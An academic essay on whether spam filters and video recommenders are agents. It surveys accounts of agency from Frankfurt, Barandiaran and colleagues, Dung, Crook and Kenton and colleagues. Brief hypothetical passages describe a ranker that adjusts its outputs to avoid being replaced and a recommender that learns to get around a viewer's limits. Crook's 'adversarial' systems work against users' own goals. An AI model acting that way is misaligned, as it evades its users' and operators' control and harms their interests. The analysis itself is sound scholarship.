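When a filter learns to keep complaints low, its operator is the one who wants few complaints, and Butlin's conditions don't require that the filter benefit from them. Some writers who take spiders and bacteria as their models think this leaves out something essential. They hold that an agent is a whole creature that controls its own behaviour. The most demanding version of this view adds that the agent's goals must come from its own need to stay in existence.

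### Guidance

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in "The Problem of Action" (1978), compares a walking spider with one whose legs move in the same way because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Frankfurt thinks this is the same contrast we draw between what a person does and what merely happens to her. If so, the contrast can't depend on having reasons that one could give to others, because spiders have none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference for Frankfurt is that the walking spider directly controls its legs.

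Frankfurt's test for whether a person is acting is "whether or not the movements as they occur are under the person's guidance". *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* defends this test against theories that identify actions by what caused the movement. Davidson's climber had a want and a belief that unnerved him so much that his grip on the rope loosened. Under Frankfurt's test, he did not act, whatever caused the loosening, because he was not guiding his hand. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never correct them, but she is still guiding the car if she is ready to step in.

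A movement can also adjust to circumstances without the person guiding it. For example, a person's pupils widen when the light fades. The adjustment serves a purpose, but a mechanism inside the person makes it, not the person herself.

The naive Bayes filter hardly adjusts anything. If a spammer adds "meeting" to lower a message's score, the score drops and the filter does nothing to compensate. A recommender can correct its course during a visit. If a viewer skips three cooking videos in a row, the next batch may contain fewer of them. The pupils of a person's eyes also adjust, though, when the light changes. To decide whether the recommender or a mechanism inside it guides the correction, we would have to know what the recommender is apart from its mechanisms. A person is clearly more than her pupils, but it is hard to find anything in a ranking program, apart from its mechanisms, that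 could be guiding them.

Philosophers have since extended Frankfurt's idea to habitual and automatic actions. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds problems with the existing versions of this theory and prefers Anscombe's approach, which would bring back the "Why?" test that the filter fails.

Tyler Burge's "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms" (2009), as quoted by Wong, describes action as "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism". The behavior must come from the individual's central capacities and not purely from its sub-systems. This doesn't require a brain. A paramecium, a single cell, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way, and Burge counts its swimming as primitive agency.

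In Microsoft's mail service, each step passes a result to the next, which is a weak form of coordination. A recommender is more centralised, because its last stage combines several predictions into a single ranking. But this shows only that one part of the program coordinates the others. Burge's condition concerns the behaviour of a whole individual, and we do not yet know whether the ranking program is one.

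### Three conditions

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), try to say what makes something an individual in the first place. They begin with an ordinary description of an agent as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they draw three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so that no observer has to draw the boundary for it.
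- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of its dealings with its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates those dealings by a standard of its own, which it can meet or fail to meet.

They test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| A cell taking in water by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
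| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium qualifies as an agent on this view even though its mechanisms are very simple. It registers whether the concentration of sugar is rising or falling, and changes how often its flagella (the threads that propel it) reverse their rotation. It has no information about where it is. A recommender takes in far more about each viewer than the bacterium does about its pond, so if only the bacterium is an agent, the reason can't be that the recommender is too simple. Fermín Fulda also places bacteria between machines and thinkers, because they are too adaptive to be mere machines but lack thinkers' open-ended responsiveness to rational norms.

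Barandiaran and colleagues explain individuality by how a system's processes depend on one another. A bacterium's chemical reactions produce its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together to react. In an individual, every process must depend on at least one other and make at least one other possible, and each would run down if cut off from the rest. A desk with its lamp, pen and computer is not an individual in this sense, even if someone finds it useful to call them all "the workplace", because the lamp, for example, does nothing to keep the pen in existence.

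They reject two simple ways of defining an active source. One looks at which side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird gets most of its motion from the wind and is still flying somewhere. The other looks for statistical signs of which side influences the other. A woman who dives off a cliff and a woman who falls off it move in almost the same way once they are in the air, though, and only the diver has acted. So the three writers look at who changes the terms of the interaction:

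dS/dt = F(S, E), under conditions Q

dE/dt = G(S, E), under conditions Q

Δp = H(S), over a time T, where p is one of the conditions in Q

S is the state of the system and E the state of its surroundings. In the first two lines, which are symmetrical, each side affects how the other changes. In the third, the system also changes, for a certain time, one of the conditions under which they affect each other. The diver tenses her legs and so turns an interaction with solid ground into a free fall, in which gravity pulls her down.

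Both systems can easily meet this condition on its own. For a recommender, p could be the set of videos on the screen, since a viewer can only tap on what is there. For a spam filter, p could be whether a message is put where the recipient will look. But a turnstile can meet the condition too, since it changes the terms on which people enter a station. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that their account of this condition is incomplete, and the other two conditions do more to distinguish agents from other systems.

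### Which thing is the filter?

"The filter" could mean the file that holds the trained model. The file is an arrangement of stored numbers that does nothing until a computer runs it, and the numbers do not produce or repair one another. If the file is an individual at all, it is one in the same sense as a printed recipe.

"The spam filter" could also mean one running copy of the program. A large mail service may run thousands of identical copies, start more when traffic is heavy and shut them down at night. If one crashes while scoring the job offer, another can score it instead, and nobody will care which copy did it. A running copy at least consists of processes, some of which depend on one another. But these processes do not make the processor, keep it cool or supply its electricity, and the operator decides when a copy starts and stops. Tomczyk (2024) argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?*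 that artificial systems in general have no authentic boundaries, because a designer always sets them.

The third candidate is the whole service, and it has the best claim. A video platform's recommendations attract viewers, the viewers attract advertisers, and the advertisers' money pays for the electricity and the engineers that keep the recommendations coming. If any of these stopped for long, the others would run down. That looks like the kind of network Barandiaran and colleagues describe. However, it includes the company's staff, so the individual we have found is something like the company. The ranking program is a part of it, much as the mechanism that widens the pupils is a part of a person. (Groups that include software raise further questions about whose action an output is.)

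Fred Cummins has objected that the boundary depends on the observer. The kitten is not an agent when its mother warms it, because the movement comes from her. But if we treat the kitten and its family as one system, the movement comes from inside, and by Cummins's reasoning that system meets all three conditions. Tomczyk accepts this and reports that others in this tradition also give the observer a role in identifying agents.

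This sounds like the problem with Floridi and Sanders's levels of abstraction, where the same filter was an agent for its user but not for its engineer. The problem is less serious here because an observer chooses only where to look for a network. Her choice does not determine whether the processes she finds there sustain one another, so drawing a boundary around a model file does not make the file maintain itself.

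### Waiting for someone to open the app

Waiting for input does not rule out agency. A recommender usually ranks nothing until someone opens the app, and a spam filter scores nothing until a message arrives, but a spider may also sit motionless in its web until a fly hits it. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to change the terms of an interaction at certain times, not constantly. Many apps also send notifications to people who have not opened them. Engineers could make a recommender run unprompted by adding a timer, but that alone would not make it an agent.

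Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, treats responsiveness to slight signals as typical of agents. A whispered word carries about a billionth of a joule and can set millions of people travelling to another country, while pushing them there would take at least a billion joules. He infers that they move for reasons, in a sense loose enough to cover what moves migrating birds. The size of the energy gap doesn't help to classify machines, though, because the signal that delivers an email also carries far less energy than a data centre uses to process it.

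The philosopher Rüdiger Bittner goes much further in defence of reacting. In *Doing Things for Reasons* (2001), he argues that to do something for a reason is to respond to a state of affairs, which is itself the reason. Tollon (2023), in *Reactive agency and technology*, explains the idea with Bittner's example of chess. If your rook threatens my bishop and I move a pawn between them, my reason is the threat on the board, and the history of the game up to that point explains my move. Bittner thinks the rest of life is similar. Even someone who resists a bar of chocolate at the checkout is responding to something, such as what chocolate does to her health, rather than rising above all temptation by an effort of will.

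If Bittner is right, the fact that a recommender only responds doesn't show that it can't act. The viewer opens the app because of a notification, the recommender ranks videos because she opened it, and she taps on one because it is at the top. Every step is a response to the one before, and we count some of them as actions. But Bittner also requires an agent to be at least minimally aware of what it is responding to. If registering the word "prize" counted as awareness, a thermostat would be aware of the cold, so this objection to the naive Bayes filter remains.

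Tollon himself rejects the account, even for people. Suppose he took an umbrella because he wrongly believed it was raining. There was no rain for him to respond to, yet he surely had a reason. Bittner could say that Tollon was responding to a weather forecast. But if Tollon had misread tomorrow's forecast as today's, we would still have to mention what he believed to explain why he took the umbrella.

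The filter sent the job offer to junk because the offer contained "prize" and the filter had certain word counts. Both are plain facts, and they explain the mistake completely without our having to say what the filter took the message to be. So this kind of case, which is a problem for Bittner's theory of human action, is not a problem for a purely reactive account of the filter. This suggests that the filter lacks something that people have.

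Tollon's other objection is that if all the reasons are out in the world, we learn very little about an agent from its actions. Two people stand in the same queue in front of the same chocolate, and only one buys it. To explain the difference, we have to say something about who they are. Recommenders can differ like this too. Given the same videos, one that sorts by clicks and one that sorts by watch time may put different ones first. To explain this difference, we have to mention each system's scoring formula. But each system has its formula because the operator chose it, and nothing about the recommender itself made one formula better for it than the other.

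Tollon still thinks Bittner is right to stress how far surroundings shape what people do. He borrows the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". Fulda defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances. A recommender responds to what is available, such as a newly uploaded video, but the video is an affordance for it only if things can be good or bad for a recommender.

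### What a mistake costs

When the filter hides the job offer, the applicant loses a chance of a job and the design firm loses a candidate. The operator may eventually lose a customer. The filter runs as it did before. By contrast, a bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way runs short of sugar and eventually dies.

Barandiaran and colleagues derive an agent's norms from this kind of danger. A bacterium can fail because it must do certain things to go on existing, and its own metabolism determines what those things are. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit, because moving according to the laws of nature is not a task. A spam filter can fail only by a standard that people set when they labelled the training mail and chose the threshold of 0.9. Barandiaran and colleagues add that a sub-system which regulates by a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the whole system, acts as an external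 constraint on that system. An engineer's scoring formula seems to be such a constraint. Reinforcement learning would not change this verdict, since a reward is a number and receiving less of it does not put a recommender in danger.

Someone might reply that bad results do endanger a filter. Operators replace filters that let through too much spam, and a ranker that loses an A/B test may never run again. Accurate outputs therefore help keep the system in service, and Barandiaran and colleagues call a change adaptive if it helps maintain some of the processes that make up the system. The operator does the maintaining, but that doesn't defeat the reply, because they credit the kitten with a norm of its own even though it depends on its mother for warmth.

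I think most defenders of the view would say the reply fails because the kitten needs warmth whether or not anyone provides it. Its body constantly loses heat and uses energy, and it will break down unless something makes up the loss. A stored model has no such need, since an engineer can leave the file on a disk for ten years and then run it again. People also keep a kitchen knife because it cuts well, but it would be strange to say that the knife has a stake in being sharp.

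The filter also does nothing to avoid replacement, the danger it supposedly faces. It scores messages on the morning before it is replaced exactly as it did on its first day, whereas a bacterium changes how it swims when sugar runs low. Because the operator keeps the filter for its results, the filter has a function in the sense that a heart has one. A failing heart is bad for the patient rather than for the heart, and a failing filter is likewise bad for the operator rather than for the filter.

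A ranker would be a harder case if engineers gave it its own test results and it shifted towards whatever wins tests whenever it was losing. It would then be regulating its outputs in response to a threat to its continued use. The bacterium did not design its own tendencies, so the ranker should not be ruled out because engineers installed this one. A better objection is that losing means only that the operator stops running the program, which can start again tomorrow in the same condition. It is not obvious whether that is more like death or sleep, and the comparison with organisms gives little help in deciding.

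### Does the view simply favour living things?

Wong extends the charge of chauvinism to architectural approaches in general, including these accounts. Excluding other designs fairly requires a reason to think that they cannot support agency. A critic could say that proponents of metabolic accounts have no such reason and have merely defined agents as things that resemble bacteria.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that living is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that the processes in the network might be patterns of brain activity or even social habits. Tomczyk suggests that an artificial agent of this kind would function just like a living organism without being alive in the biological sense. A recommender that qualified might sell advertising, rent its own servers with the proceeds, replace parts of itself that stopped working, and change its rankings when it could no longer cover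 the rent. It would have no cells, but its errors would have consequences for it.

A candle flame keeps itself going for hours by melting the wax that feeds it, but few people would call it an agent. Tomczyk reports that, for Di Paolo, an agent must not only maintain itself but also be able to adjust to improve its situation when conditions worsen. The flame can't do this, because it just burns whatever wax reaches it until none is left.

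The best defence of these accounts against the charge of chauvinism is that they identify whose goal a behaviour serves, which the other accounts leave open. The thermostat keeps the room at 20 degrees for the people in it, while the bacterium finds sugar for itself. Dennett's stance lets us say that both "want" something, and a recommender can meet Butlin's conditions for having a goal even if nothing will ever help or harm it. If having a goal differs from serving someone else's, accounts based on self-maintenance at least explain how.

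The view explains human goals less well. Tomczyk points out that people write books and vote in elections, which does not directly keep their bodies alive. Some people knowingly act in ways that will kill them. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that come from psychological or cultural forms of life that sustain themselves, as a habit does when each repetition makes the next more likely. This covers the human cases better, but it also makes the view rule out fewer systems, because a recommender and its audience can form a similar self-sustaining pattern. The system shows cooking videos to a viewer, she watches them, her viewing enters the training log, and the next version of the model shows her more.

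This loop even adjusts when something threatens it. If she gets tired of cooking videos, the system recommends gardening videos, she keeps watching, and the log keeps filling. The loop, which includes the viewer as well as the program, is the strongest case for a recommender on this view. But it lacks the mutual dependence that makes a bacterium fragile. If she deletes the app, the loop ends, but the model's stored numbers don't change, and the program keeps ranking videos for everyone else.

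## Degrees of agency, and agency as a practical question

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can be an agent on Butlin's account and fail to be one on Barandiaran and colleagues' account. Some philosophers conclude that we should stop asking for a yes-or-no answer. One alternative is to describe how far a system has each of several abilities that matter for agency. Another is to ask what part the system should play in practices such as delegating tasks and assigning blame, without first settling what it is.

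### A scale with a middle level

Longin proposes a single scale of agency. He thinks Davidson's view excludes every current machine, while the view of Barandiaran and colleagues admits them all, so neither can distinguish a diagnostic program from a humanoid robot. He puts these two views at the ends of the scale and looks for something in between. However, he reads the second view loosely, because he counts any programmed goal as a norm of the system's own, while Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to generate its norms itself.

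His candidate for the middle level is the minimal theory of mind, which psychologists have used to explain how young children and apes track what others believe without a full concept of belief. A system at this level links the movements of things to goals. It also registers where it encountered an object and keeps acting as if the object were still there. If a child with these abilities sees someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, and then sees the toy being moved, the child can expect that person to look in the box.

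Longin denies that systems built to make recommendations reach the middle level, because they either follow rules their designers wrote for a fixed task or extrapolate patterns from data. A recommender may accurately predict that a viewer will click on a cooking video, but it does not register that she is trying to cook dinner.

It isn't clear why tracking the goals of others should be a step towards acting. A spider building a web seems to have a goal without attributing goals to anything. A single scale also puts every system in one order, which is awkward when a program plans better than a cat but does nothing until someone starts it.

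### Five dimensions

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) avoids this problem by using five dimensions. A system's agency profile consists of its scores on all five. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If each system scores higher than the other on some dimension, neither has more agency overall.

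The most basic dimension is goal-directedness. A system has it to a minimal degree if it aims for certain states in many situations and tries to maintain them when something disturbs them. Dung interprets "aims for" as Dennett would, so the system has a goal if attributing one helps us predict, understand or control what it does. Bacteria and chess programs have goals in this sense, but a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't consistently seek any state.

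A high degree of goal-directedness requires the system to represent how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which outputs lead to them. Psychologists test animals for this by making an outcome less valuable. For example, they train a rat to press a lever for food and then make the food unappealing. The rat will press less if it was pressing to get the food, but will carry on if it was pressing out of habit.

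A similar test can be applied to the two-item recommender from earlier. It learned to show item B first because the item that followed earned 0.9 clicks. Suppose the platform loses the rights to that later item, and the best one left earns only 0.6. Starting with B would now earn 1.1 clicks in total, less than the 1.2 from showing item A twice. A recommender that plans with a model will recalculate and show A once its model is updated to reflect the loss. One that only stored the old total of 1.4 for B will keep showing B until further experience lowers that number.

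Autonomy, in Dung's sense, requires at least the ability to start doing something without being asked. Animals have this ability, and so do video-game programs that keep playing without prompts, but ChatGPT responds only when prompted. A highly autonomous system also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers built in, and it can develop goals they did not intend. A spam filter that learned all its word counts but runs only when mail arrives lacks even minimal autonomy.

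Dung uses the term "efficacy" for a system's direct impact on the world, measured by how much the system needs people to have effects. A system has no efficacy if it only presents information for a person to act on, a little if it controls something while a person supervises and corrects it, and a lot if it can pursue its goals in the physical world without human help. Someone with locked-in syndrome who can communicate only with her eyes has low efficacy but scores high on all the other dimensions of agency.

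Planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal. Dung follows Butlin in setting the minimum at a learned sensitivity to instrumental value. A system that can pursue a goal over many steps scores higher.

The last dimension is intentionality, or acting for reasons. Dung disagrees with Butlin's claim that a system acts for reasons if it uses a model to search ahead. He thinks this ability is just a high degree of goal-directedness. He proposes that a system has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. The beliefs must be states that the system can combine with different goals and adjust in light of new evidence. He does not require consciousness.

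### Four systems compared

The table applies these dimensions to two spam and recommendation systems trained on labelled data, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, and a newer kind of system that gives a language model memory, tools and the ability to plan. The two unmarked ratings follow what Dung says about reinforcement learning in general. The ratings marked † apply his definitions to systems that he does not rate.

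| | Naive Bayes spam filter | Supervised ranker | Reinforcement-learning recommender | Recommender or email assistant with memory, tools and planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | None† | Minimal at most† | Minimal, and high if it plans with a model | Minimal or higher† |
| Autonomy | None† | None† | None, or minimal if it sends notifications unprompted† | None, or minimal if it starts tasks unprompted† |
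| Efficacy | None† | None† | None, or low with autoplay† | None to low, depending on its tools† |
| Planning | None† | None† | Minimal | Minimal or higher† |
| Intentionality | None† | None† | None† | Uncertain† |

Dung defines efficacy as the effect of goal-directed behaviour, so a spam filter without goals has no efficacy. This may be surprising, because the filter moves messages with nobody's help and so seems to have more direct impact than a recommender, which only shows a viewer some videos and lets her choose. Autoplay gives a recommender a little efficacy because the next video starts unless the viewer stops it.

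### What memory, tools and planning add

Building a recommender on a language model does not by itself change its profile of agency. Lin and colleagues point out that many such recommenders still only respond to prompts. Their scale of autonomy runs from passive rankers at level 0 to an imagined society of agents at level 6. Systems at level 3 call tools. Over 40% of the papers they reviewed describe level 4 systems, in which a single agent plans, acts, checks the results and keeps a structured long-term memory.

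One example is RecMind, which *The Future is Agentic* (Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo, 2025) describes as a language model with a planning component, a long-term memory of user profiles and tools for retrieving product information. An ordinary ranker scores its candidates once, whereas RecMind can plan a series of queries, for example to check a product's ratings or availability, and then refine its suggestions based on the results and what the user says.

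To illustrate this kind of system, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo imagine someone asking for help with a Mickey Mouse birthday party. The system asks about dietary restrictions, and she says the food must be gluten-free. After seeing suggestions, she asks for a larger cake and balloons. The system has to remember the dietary restriction while it changes the cake, and check that everything still fits the theme. This is close to what Dung means by maintaining a goal in the face of disturbance, although the user supplied the goal.

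Such a system's planning score depends on where its plan comes from. Dung would not count it as planning if the system followed a fixed sequence of steps that engineers wrote. The system is more plausibly planning if its model uses something it learned to work out that it should check a cake's ingredients before recommending the cake.

Tools increase efficacy only if they can change something. RecMind's retrieval tools bring in information, but a person still decides what to buy. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can book a flight or complete a purchase themselves. An email assistant would have some efficacy if it could send replies and delete messages, but none if it only drafted replies for its user to send.

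Intentionality is the hardest to rate. A language model can criticise its own plan and then change it. This is better evidence of acting for reasons than an explanation given after the output, because the criticism can affect what the model does next. But the model may have criticised the plan only because it was instructed to, and it is unclear whether in doing so it endorses or rejects reasons of its own.

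A system that scores higher on these dimensions is not necessarily a better recommender. In a pilot study with Amazon data, Yousefi Maragheh and Deldjoo compared a single call to a language model with pipelines of several agents. On representative samples, none of the pipelines improved the results without extra cost. They were useful mainly for people with unusually varied histories.

### An agent that nobody notices

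In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight dimensions of agency drawn from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI research. He applies them to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose videos that maximise watch time on a platform like YouTube.

| Dimension | Meaning | Crook's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably bringing about certain states in varied contexts | High |
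| Structural coherence | Having parts that work together | High |
| Learning | Changing behaviour with experience | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Changing behaviour with context | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy | Starting actions without outside prompting | Low to moderate |
| Temporal coherence | Coordinating earlier and later actions | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity | Reflecting on goals, preferences and reasons | Very low |
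| Embodiment | Having a physical body in an environment | Very low |

Crook rates the recommender highly for goal-directedness and structural coherence because training adjusts the whole network towards one objective. The same is true of many supervised rankers, so these two ratings do not depend on reinforcement learning. Dung could rate the same recommender's goal-directedness differently, because he would also consider whether it represents the outcomes of its recommendations.

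Crook is mainly interested in the combination of high and low ratings. He argues that people recognise agents automatically, mostly from signs such as a body, self-propelled movement, the pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling stray dog sees that it doesn't want her to pass, and she may change her route. A recommender gives her few of these signs. It has no body and waits for her to open the app, but it learns and adapts in ways that can make it hard for her to stick to her own goals.

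This matters when the system is what Crook calls adversarial, meaning that it behaves as if it were maximising a measure that depends on the user acting against her higher-order goals. These are goals she has chosen on reflection, such as looking after her health. A system can be adversarial without anyone intending it and without representing her goals.

Crook thinks this helps to explain digital addiction if four conditions hold. People must suffer harm because they act against their higher-order goals when they use the system, and the system must be adversarial towards them. It must also be true that they would have suffered less if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities, and that they would have suffered less if they had recognised it as an agent.

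He has some evidence for each condition. Many people report spending more time on these platforms than they would like, and the platforms' advertising business depends on attention. He also cites a 2018 study by Hasan and colleagues that linked recommender use to excessive use of video sites. For the condition about recognition, he relies on experiments in which describing a system differently changed how people responded to it. He calls this evidence merely suggestive.

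The evidence that recommenders are adversarial is also open to question. An hour of viewing adds the same amount to total watch time whether the viewer enjoyed it or regrets it, so increasing the total only sometimes requires her to watch against her better judgement. Crook can reply that it does require this of people who already watch more than they want to. But the study of excessive use doesn't show that agent-like abilities caused the harm, since a fixed list of well-chosen videos might also keep people watching for too long.

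Crook suggests that the law could require platforms to tell people when they are dealing with a partially agential system, if research shows that such notices make people more careful. That research would be a useful test of his explanation, but it would not show whether the system acts, because people might be more careful around something they only imagined to be an agent.

### Where does action begin?

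Under both profiles, whether a system is an agent at all remains a yes-or-no question. Dung holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness is not an agent and scores zero on every other dimension. Crook also calls some degree of goal-directedness a plausible requirement for agency. Whether a spam filter is an agent therefore depends on how much goal-directedness agency requires.

Dung's examples make it hard to say where that is. He thinks saying a calculator has the goal of calculating correctly adds nothing, but that we can best predict a large language model by assuming its goal is to predict text accurately. It isn't obvious that the model seeks out or maintains a state of the world any more than the calculator does. The clearest difference is that nobody can predict the model by working through its weights. If that difference is what matters, a neural spam filter might have a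 goal that a naive Bayes filter doing the same job lacks, as with Orseau and colleagues' method.

Accepting that there are different kinds of agency also leaves open whether AI systems have any of them. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency, but argue that current AI systems have no genuine agency because they work within rigid, pre-programmed objectives and cannot authentically shape their engagement with the world. They do not rule out that future systems might have it.

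Tollon's question also concerns outputs, while a profile describes a whole system. In Wong's terms, a profile addresses the problem of agenthood but not the problem of action. Someone who uses profiles therefore needs another rule, perhaps that an output is an action if it results from the abilities that make the system an agent. Under this rule, a recommender might act when it ranks videos to obtain a later reward, but not when a bug shuffles the list.

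Needing a threshold is not a serious objection to profiles. People grow up gradually, and lawmakers still have to choose a voting age. But a suitable age for voting may not be suitable for driving, and the right threshold for agency may likewise depend on what we use it for.

Dung thinks that agency profiles could help determine which AI systems matter morally for their own sake, where the ability to reflect on and endorse one's interests may be especially important. He thinks they could also help identify systems that might seek power, where planning, autonomy and efficacy matter more. He leaves open whether his account captures the nature of agency or is only a useful way of classifying systems.

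### Agency as a role

Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, begin with the practical purpose. They discuss moral agency, the capacity to do wrong, which is narrower than the capacity to act. Most people would say that a dog can act, but not that it can do wrong.

Behdadi and Munthe review a long dispute about whether machines could be moral agents. One side requires rationality, free will and consciousness, and the other, which includes Floridi and Sanders, requires only certain kinds of behaviour. Behdadi and Munthe find that the participants often mean different things by "moral agent", and that the dispute has little effect on what anyone should do. Someone who thinks moral agents must be conscious still has to rely on what she can observe to judge whether others are conscious, so in practice she may treat a machine just as someone who thinks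 only behaviour matters would.

Behdadi and Munthe propose that philosophers ask how far machines should take part in practices that normally involve moral agents, such as holding someone responsible, instead of asking what makes something a moral agent. People could debate the new question without using the term "moral agent". One existing suggestion is that machines should share agency and responsibility with the people they work with. Another compares machines to dogs bred and trained for particular tasks. For very advanced machines, Behdadi and Munthe think a better comparison might be with children, whom we treat as more responsible as they grow up.

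The lost job offer shows the appeal of this approach. The company that runs the filter has to decide whether to let it delete messages or only move them to a folder, who will answer the applicant's complaint, and when mistakes should lead to retraining. The company can decide all of this without knowing whether the filter acted.

Abdollahpouri and colleagues treat delegation similarly, although they are writing about agents that receive recommendations and act on them. They suggest that a choice is safe to delegate when people can state their preferences in advance, software can check the result, and little is at stake. Reordering printer paper meets these conditions, but planning a honeymoon does not. Spam filtering meets them only in part. People know that they don't want scams, but they seldom notice when a wanted message disappears, and missing a job offer can be a serious loss. This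 is a good reason to prefer a junk folder to silent deletion, whatever we think about the filter's agency.

In *Artificial Systems*, a conference talk, Tollon applies a practical approach to agency in general. He argues that agency is ascriptive, meaning that people attribute it rather than discover it in the world. When they attribute it, they are interested in whether the agent is responsible for its actions. Legal guardianship is a similar kind of status, since examining a guardian's body or brain would not reveal it.

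On this view, we should ask what reason we have to treat the filter's output as an action. If we want to hold someone responsible for the lost job offer, the filter is a poor choice. It cannot apologise or pay compensation, and blaming it will not change its word counts. Treating the filter as an agent also does not automatically excuse the people who run it.

### Do the facts come back in?

But these are facts about the filter. We don't hold babies or the weather responsible either, and our reasons concern what they can understand and control. To decide whether a system belongs in the practice of holding others responsible, we need some idea of which abilities the practice requires, and that looks a lot like an account of what an agent is.

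The phrase "responsible for its actions" raises the same difficulty. If an email assistant sends an insulting reply and then a power cut deletes a draft, we might consider holding the assistant responsible for the reply but not for the deletion. We seem to need to know which event was the assistant's action before we can ask whether it was responsible.

Behdadi and Munthe encounter a version of this problem. Any test that keeps machines out of our moral practices may also exclude some humans who should be included, while a test that includes all of those humans may admit machines with no good claim to inclusion. They are unsure how serious this is, but choosing between such tests means comparing the abilities of humans and machines. They accept that features from the older dispute, such as rationality and independence, can still matter in an ethical argument.

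Tollon replies that we should ask what reasons we have for caring whether artificial systems are agents, rather than whether they are agents as a matter of how the world is. He can still accept that facts about a system matter, but on his view our reasons determine which facts are relevant, and once we know those facts, there is no further fact about whether the system is really an agent.

The reply also helps with mistaken ascriptions. Courts in medieval Europe sometimes put pigs on trial for killing children. Tollon can deny that this made the pigs agents by saying that the courts had no good reason to hold them responsible. But the courts' reasons were bad partly because of what pigs are like, so agency cannot depend only on what people choose to ascribe.

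We also have reasons other than responsibility to be interested in agency. We do not blame a dog for digging up a bone, but if we want to keep it out of the garden, we need to know whether it will look for a way around the fence. Tollon counts the dog's digging as mere doing, so his view is at least consistent. Someone who thinks the dog acts can reply that its ability to pursue a goal in different ways makes this true, whether or not anyone is interested in that ability.

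Suppose a viewer limits how many cooking videos a recommender shows her, and it starts showing her restaurant videos that keep her watching just as long. She would want to know whether the system had learned to get around limits of this kind or had simply ranked the next most popular videos. The answer would affect what she should do, even if it made no sense to blame the system in either case.

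## Whether recommenders choose outputs for their effects

One test of whether the recommender had learned to get around the viewer's limit on cooking videos would be to stop the restaurant videos from keeping her on the app. A system that recommended them to keep her there would eventually drop them, while a system that ranked by popularity would keep showing them as long as they stayed popular.

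On several views of agency, whether a recommender can act depends on whether it chooses outputs for their effects. On Butlin's account, for example, an output is an action only if the system learned to produce it partly because of its effects. The most detailed evidence on whether recommenders on real platforms meet this condition comes from simulations.

### Changing what an output does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its outputs affected the world differently. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The ground is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it heads for with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

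0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse reaches the square it heads for only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the ice will head left in order to slide right.

A rock that happens to be the right size may block a pipe as well as a purpose-made plug would. But the rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues think that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such accidents for agency, because it relies only on what a system actually does.

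The test can also separate a system's goals from its means, by cutting a variable off from everything it affects. The mouse cares which square it reaches only while some squares offer a better chance of cheese than others. If a recommender seeks clicks only because they lead to longer visits, then once clicks no longer affect visit length, changes in what gets clicks should no longer change its policy.

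The result often depends on whether we count the process that made the system as part of it. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone fails the test. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where they count the training process as an agent but generally not the frozen policy it produces. Butlin counts the frozen policy as an agent too.

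The naive Bayes spam filter is more like the thermostat. Suppose a mail provider starts deleting junk mail after an hour, so a misfiled job offer is lost for good. The filter will still send every message that scores above 0.9 to the junk folder. Retraining will not change this, because the labels will be the same. The engineers might raise the threshold, but then the filter and the engineers together will have adapted, rather than the filter alone.

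Retraining responds to how the engineers score the outputs. If someone swapped the labels, training would produce a filter that sent wanted mail to junk. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the training process could therefore be an agent whose goal is to match the labels, which is much narrower than the goal of keeping an inbox clear.

In the earlier recommender example, if the sensational clip no longer put people off coming back, tomorrow's reward would be 0.9 after either the clip or the quieter video. With γ at 0.9, the clip's total would rise from 1.18 to 1.81, while the quieter video's would stay at 1.41.

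| Recommender | Before the change | Immediately after | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandit | Clip | Clip | Clip |
| Reinforcement learning, frozen, no model | Quieter video | Quieter video | Clip |
| Reinforcement learning with a model of viewers | Quieter video | Clip, if the model includes the change | Clip |

The bandit shows the clip throughout, so it never chooses the clip for its effect on tomorrow's visit, even though the clip does affect that visit. It would change its output if the clip stopped earning clicks today. A bandit that is still learning can therefore pass Kenton and colleagues' test as a system with a very short-term goal, though it would still fail Butlin's.

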